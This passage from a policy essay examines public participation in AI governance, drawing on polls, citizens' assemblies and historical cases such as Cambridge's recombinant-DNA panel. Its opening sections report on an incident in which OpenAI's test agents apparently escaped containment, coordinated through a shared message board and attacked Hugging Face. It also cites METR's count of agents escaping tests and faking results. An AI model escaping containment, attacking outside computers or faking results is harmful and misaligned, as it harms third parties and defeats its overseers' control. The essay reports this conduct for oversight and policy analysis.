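State attorneys general could investigate without SB 53. California's Rob Bonta announced an inquiry, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and others asked the company to preserve documents. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology.

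The next day a non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST sued under the state's law against unfair business practices, saying that responding to the breach diverted its work and resources. LASST wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission or causing anyone else to do so, rather than compensation for a class of victims. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

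A California law signed in 2025 prevents a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The case may therefore depend largely on what people at OpenAI knew. LASST alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The June alarm and the employees' emails could help its case, though people could have known that a test was poorly controlled without knowing that it would lead to an attack on Hugging Face.

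The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI under SB 53 in its earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. LASST has found another way to take OpenAI to court, but only after the harm occurred. If LASST wins an injunction, a court could punish OpenAI for a repeat, which would give the company a stronger reason to prevent one. The injunction would not put an inspector inside the company.

### What outsiders uncovered

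The public had no formal part in any of these decisions. People outside OpenAI depended on the victim, reporters, employees and invited researchers to tell them what had happened.

Hugging Face made the first and most important disclosure, publishing its account three days after the attack ended, before it had finished checking whether customers' data was affected. It also reported the attack to law enforcement. Other companies may be less willing to admit a breach. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, OpenAI might still have found the stolen credentials, but the public would have depended on OpenAI to reveal the attack.

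Reporters then found things the companies had not announced. Reuters first reported that the agents had also entered systems hosted by another company, Modal Labs. The agents had used a customer's unsecured program and had not compromised Modal's own platform. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. The New York Times found the employees' emails, which OpenAI's technical report does not mention in its account of the early warnings.

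OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. METR took no payment. Redwood Research says OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the shared message board and that 700 of those had joined the attack.

They did not investigate how well OpenAI had responded or whether its planned fixes were adequate. They concentrated on 7–13 July, so they did not cover the warnings in May and June. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI praised their work but told Mission Local that it hardly covered "OpenAI's organizational failures".

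OpenAI could also redact the researchers' report. In a statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the researchers said the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. A critic responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong argued that the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled the text and future access. This criticism goes too far for the findings about the models, which rest on a large body of evidence and embarrassed OpenAI. It is more persuasive about the managers, because the researchers had agreed not to examine their decisions, a limit that a manufacturer cannot impose on the NTSB after an air accident.

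Staff may have reason to fear speaking out. In October OpenAI fired three employees, who said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The public evidence does not settle who is right. A confidential reporting scheme like aviation's could have given employees another place to take their concerns.

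### How often does this happen?

The breach exposed gaps in OpenAI's response, California's law and the outside investigation, but it cannot show how common such failures are. In late July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta soon disclosed a case as well. In September, Yang reported that Google had also disclosed that an AI system had left its test environment and attacked outside computers without the company's knowledge.

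METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour. The two figures measure different things, and both lack the total number of agent runs needed to calculate a rate. Thirty thousand incidents would be 3% of a million runs but 0.003% of a billion.

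Comparisons between companies are also difficult. Yang relays that OpenAI had the most incidents it classed internally as concerning. OpenAI's models may have behaved worse, or it may have searched harder. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

### Pressure for new rules

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. On 3 September, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, joined other lawmakers in asking frontier companies to slow down, though he did not ask for a complete pause.

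Wiener also argued that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its research models closely enough, but a yearly audit could easily have missed warnings that built up over six weeks. Newsom's office replied that he had since signed SB 53, which lawmakers had designed to be updated.

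OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. After the breach, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had also opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The change may be sincere, but stricter reporting rules would also bind competitors that had disclosed less.

The breach also added to pressure on Washington. On 29 September, the day LASST sued and the New York Times published its investigation, AI executives agreed to the voluntary accord at the White House. House members Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Khanna blamed the breach on reinforcement learning and said the right response was a federal institute to regulate it.

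## What the public says and what participation changes

In polls, most Americans consistently say they want stricter rules for AI and don't trust AI companies to set them. But the share who want development to slow down ranges from about a quarter to more than three quarters, depending on the question. Polls also mostly record what people think before they have studied a subject. A few projects have given ordinary people time to study the evidence, and sometimes power over a decision.

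### Whom people trust

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026). In the survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. The result is more believable because Anthropic had no obvious reason to want it.

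In the same survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, although only a fifth trusted it. Both answers can make sense if people want strong laws but would like specialists to apply them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported strong support for a federal AI agency and a test designed by the government.

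Americans are unimpressed by what politicians have done about AI so far. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate it rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, 39% said they trusted neither party to handle AI well. Just over a fifth trusted the Democrats more, and a similar share trusted the Republicans more.

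Trust in governments to regulate AI is higher in many other countries than in the United States. The Pew Research Center asked about 28,000 adults in 25 countries in early 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country 55% did, compared with 89% in India and 44% in the United States. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product.

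### How wording moves the answers

The campaign group Public Citizen collected polls in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026), including one by Ipsos in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. But 76% agreed that people needed to keep up with AI, so many must have agreed with both. Other pollsters offered different choices and got very different results.

| Poll | What people could answer | Result |
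|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Three choices from a list of ways to make AI benefit humanity | 27% chose slowing development for safety |
| Ipsos, March 2026, cited by Public Citizen | Agree or disagree that development needs to slow down | 66% agreed |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64% said too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | One of four statements about what companies should do | 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate safety |

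The Anthropic survey offered slowing down alongside popular ideas such as making companies liable for harm, which 47% chose. Quinnipiac asked only about pace, and 77% chose to slow or stop. The Hugging Face breach also happened between the two polls, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

Some pollsters argue a case before they ask for an opinion. *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2025), a poll from the campaign group Tech Oversight, told 1,016 voters that data centres had raised energy bills, caused pollution and consumed billions in public money. It then asked whether they would support a law making "Big Tech, not taxpayers" pay the true cost. This kind of question measures how persuasive an argument is, which is useful to a campaigner, but it reveals little about what people thought beforehand.

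Questions about caution have a milder version of this problem. Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 voters whether the United States should move "quickly" on AI to lead the world or "carefully" to manage the risks. Voters chose "carefully" by 68% to 25%, but a voter could choose it and still oppose any new law. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

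Questions that state a tradeoff are more informative. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory standards to every alternative they saw. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules and chose the alternatives, but Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign for such rules, got a similar result. Support for mandatory standards is therefore probably real, even if the exact percentage means little.

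Support for a complete halt is less certain. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports majority support in a poll on a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and only 30% chose stopping in the Quinnipiac poll. People can support a bill when it is described to them and still choose a milder option when a poll offers one.

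### How much AI matters to voters

People may support a rule without caring much about it. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, found that 77% of voters considered federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent. But when Blue Rose Research (2026) had voters compare issues early in the year, AI ranked 29th out of 39, though it had risen more in importance than any other issue over the previous year.

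Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported that AI mattered more to voters than guns, climate change or abortion in Blue Rose's polling. Headlines based on that comparison can make AI sound like a top concern, even though many everyday problems still rank above it.

Frontier safety laws also don't address the AI risks that voters mention most. In Anthropic's survey, 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, and people worried more about criminals and surveillance than about AI "going rogue". In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), the most popular policy on a list shown to 1,000 adults was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay every American a dividend. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without making any model harder to misuse.

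### What happens when people deliberate

James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the deliberative poll to learn what people would think if they had time to study an issue. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing material, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same questions without the discussion, so organisers can separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of that week's news.

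In October 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative forum for Meta, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Participants became somewhat more positive about AI, and most accepted chatbots that seemed human or remembered past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta had not promised to follow the results. Meta also did not ask participants whether it should release a model with dangerous capabilities, or how much risk would be acceptable.

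In 2025 Stanford began a similar forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, and participants from the United States and India. Involving several companies gives each one less control over the questions. But all of them make or use AI, so none has much reason to ask participants whether AI development should slow down.

Governments have tried deliberation too. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 people chosen by lot for three weekends of discussion about AI in Europe. They heard from experts and gave policymakers nine main messages. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to influence it. In Britain, a panel of 11 people chosen by lot followed public events around the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and then made recommendations, but it did not take part in the summit itself.

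In March 2024, Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to find participants for a deliberation about online fraud, including adverts that used AI to imitate famous people. About 450 people, selected to resemble the population, discussed remedies in small online groups. Large majorities supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities and share liability for losses. In July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law imposing similar duties.

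The deliberation may have made the law easier to pass, but Taiwan had already restricted investment adverts in 2023 and might have gone further anyway. It probably helped that the government asked a narrow question while it was still preparing the law. The Belgian panel had a much broader subject and no pending decision to influence.

### How Anthropic let the public write rules for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether the public could write some of the rules for an AI model. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles. During training, a model compares possible answers with the principles, and the training rewards the answers that fit them better. The experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, changed who wrote the list:

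1. The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people with no familiarity with AI.
2. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave.
3. Moderators removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or technically unworkable.
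4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. The organisers kept statements that had support in both groups, merged similar ones and rewrote them as principles for training.
5. Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own, then compared them.

The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version emphasized balanced, objective answers and the needs of people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and human raters found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

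This was good evidence that public input does not have to make a model less capable. But participants had no briefing or discussion, so the experiment could not show whether learning more would have changed their minds. It also kept only statements that both groups supported, which avoided the hardest part of democracy, deciding what to do when people disagree.

The experiment had a small effect on a real product. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had used the results to add a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The rest of the constitution remained Anthropic's own, and participants had no way to object.

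### What AI companies have asked since then

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In August 2025 it published the results of its own project, called collective alignment. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave.

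Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI drafted possible changes, then adopted some and put off or rejected others. The process affected company policy more directly than Meta's forum did, and outsiders could see what OpenAI had changed. But OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the disagreements and decided which ones mattered.

Later projects have consulted more people without giving them more power. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes how Anthropic used an AI interviewer in December 2025 to question Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. The interviews can reveal hopes and fears that a multiple-choice survey would miss. They can't represent people who avoid AI or can't afford it, and Anthropic did not say that the answers would determine any particular decision.

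All of this is consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation. The companies mainly asked people how a chatbot should treat its users. They did not let the public decide when to pause development, how good security must be before a release, or what risk of catastrophe to accept.

### Cambridge and the new genetics, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, while others thought the danger was slight. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held packed public hearings, and the city council temporarily banned the riskier experiments. It also created a panel of residents to advise it.

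The city manager chose the members, who included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a businessman. None worked on recombinant DNA, and most knew little about it at the start. Over about four months they heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and held a mock trial in which experts cross-examined one another.

In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required. For example, it wanted laboratories to train their staff, monitor whether altered organisms survived in workers' bodies, and answer to a local safety committee. The council turned the advice into law in February, less than eight months after the first hearing.

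The panel accepted scientists' evidence about what might happen but did not think scientists alone should decide whether residents had to bear the risk. Its decision satisfied neither those who wanted a ban nor those who thought the federal rules were enough, but both sides could accept it. Many biotechnology companies later came to Cambridge. Supporters of the law credit its clear rules, though having Harvard and MIT nearby probably mattered more.

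The law may not have prevented any accidents. Laboratories elsewhere did similar work under the federal rules without a known disaster, and many scientists later concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated. The Cambridge case is strong evidence that non-experts can reach a workable decision about a technical risk, but it does little to show that their decision made anyone safer.

### "GM Nation?", 2003

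Before deciding whether to allow commercial genetically modified (GM) crops, Britain's government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" in the summer of 2003. It included more than 600 local meetings open to anyone. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and 54% of them said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

These people had chosen to take part, and many already had strong views. In a separate survey of a representative sample that summer, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% took neither side. The questions differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the debate clearly attracted more opponents than undecided people.

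Suppose 10% of the public firmly opposes a technology, and each opponent is 30 times as likely as anyone else to return a questionnaire. Opponents will send in about 77% of the replies. Collecting a million questionnaires instead of a thousand would not correct this.

The organisers had also recruited 77 people who were not active on the issue. These people met in small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject and met again. At first they were less hostile than those at the open meetings, but they became more worried about most of the risks as they learned more. They also saw more merit in possible medical uses and benefits for poorer countries. The open debate had therefore exaggerated opposition, but more information did not simply make people accept the technology.

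In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban and said it would judge each crop separately. It opposed two types of crop after farm trials found that the way farmers managed them harmed wildlife. It conditionally approved a type of maize, which the manufacturer soon withdrew. The farm trials had a clearer effect on these decisions than the debate did. The debate had ended before the trial results came out, so participants could not consider the best new evidence.

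### Votes on data centres

Local people have more power over data centres than over the AI models that run in them. A company that wants to build one usually needs planning permission and electricity, and often water or a tax agreement. Local governments can refuse some of these.

In August 2025, after angry public meetings, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue. The residents changed the project but didn't stop it, as the developer decided to build outside the city and switched to a cooling system that used far less water. Even if a city drove away an AI data centre altogether, the developer might just build it in another town.

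Voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, gained a more lasting power. After the city approved a huge campus for OpenAI and Oracle, opponents collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and in April 2026 voters passed a measure requiring their approval for future large tax-financing deals. The measure did not cancel the existing project, but the next developer seeking such a deal will have to persuade voters as well as the council.

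These fights are mainly about local effects. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use as reasons. Blocking a data centre might slow AI development a little by making computing power scarcer, but it would not make a developer test its models. The same building could run both a very safe model and a dangerous one. Unlike a nuclear waste site, a dangerous model could also do most of its harm far from the town that voted.

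Ballot measures can also reflect the interests of whoever can afford to write and promote them. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged two competing California ballot proposals on chatbots and children. A direct vote would have given the public the final decision, but only on a text that OpenAI had helped write.

### The 2026 midterm elections

AI became an issue in the November 2026 congressional elections. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, higher electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm reported that Democrats won 256 seats in the House of Representatives and 55 in the Senate, which will give them control of both.

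The election was not a referendum on AI safety. The firm says many factors influenced it, and the AI issues it lists do not include the catastrophic risks that the three main bills in Congress address. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported strong support for safety measures just before the vote, but support in a poll cannot show how many people chose a candidate because of AI safety.

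The new majorities will still matter because they will control hearings and can demand documents from companies and agencies. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how developers test their models and whether political changes have weakened CAISI, the federal testing centre. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. An election can therefore make voluntary promises more reliable by making false ones riskier, but it can also lead cautious lawyers to recommend promising less.

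The Democrats still cannot pass an AI law alone if President Trump vetoes it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. The Democrats would need about a dozen Republicans in the Senate and more than 20 in the House, even if they won every House seat still undecided. Public support across party lines could help them find those votes, especially if Republicans fear losing their seats.

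### Do people know enough?

Most people have limited knowledge of advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), based on a survey of 2,000 adults, describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep". But the public may understand the current state of AI better than this suggests.

In August 2026 Anthropic put many of the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with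 5% of American workers.

Staff see new models earlier and may well be right, but they also work for a company whose success depends on rapid progress. The difference in expectations matters for public participation because people who expect slow progress may accept weak rules. In both groups, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. This suggests better information about AI's abilities could change people's views on policy without first changing their values.

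Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people oppose regulation. In Anthropic's earlier survey, 74% of people who used AI every day for both work and personal life wanted government involvement, compared with 71% of all respondents. But these heavy users were less keen to slow or stop development. Using AI may have reassured them, or people who like AI may use it more.

The Cambridge panel is better evidence that people can learn enough to make a particular decision. Its members had a limited question, months to answer it and access to opposing experts. A one-minute poll gives people none of these, so politicians should treat polls as a sign of what worries the public, not as instructions.

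### Is participation too slow, or too easy to capture?

A process as long as Cambridge's could easily fall behind AI development. The city's moratorium delayed researchers' riskier experiments while the panel met, so residents weren't exposed to the risk they were worried about. Without a similar pause, an AI assembly might still be discussing a model's dangers after millions of people had started using it.

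Organised groups can distort public debate. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes how the American Innovators Network, a technology lobby group, fought New York's AI safety bill in 2025. The group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, including one that covered recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and organising online petitions. Its Google adverts against the act appeared more than six million times. A legislator who received the resulting letters would struggle to tell how many of the writers would have cared without the campaign.

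Choosing participants by lot keeps out a lobby group's recruits, but the group can still lobby the politicians who receive the recommendations. It also doesn't stop a sponsor from influencing the result by writing the question. In the Stanford forums and the two companies' projects, outsiders can examine who took part and what they said, but the companies kept control of the agenda and the final decision.

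A government could run such an assembly instead and promise to reply publicly to each recommendation. It would need to consult the public before deciding, as Taiwan did, and give participants the most important evidence, which Britain could not do in 2003. For frontier AI, that evidence would include test results that companies now keep private.

### What the public can decide

Members of the public have made reasonable decisions about where to put a hazardous facility, what safeguards they want in return for accepting it, and how a chatbot should treat them. These questions depend partly on values. A citizens' assembly could similarly recommend how much risk of catastrophe society should accept from a new model.

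None of these cases shows ordinary participants finding a hidden technical fault. The Cambridge panel chose among precautions that experts could explain to it. Farm trials, not public meetings, revealed that GM crops harmed wildlife. In Indonesia, villagers who attended meetings reduced the theft of wages but not of road materials, which were harder to check. AIDS activists did improve the design of drug trials, but they had spent years studying them and had direct experience of the disease.

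AI users are unlikely to discover on their own that a model can recognise a safety test, or that its safeguards fail against an unusual attack. If a public assembly set a limit on acceptable risk, skilled testers would still have to check whether a model met it, and someone would need the power to stop the model if it did not.
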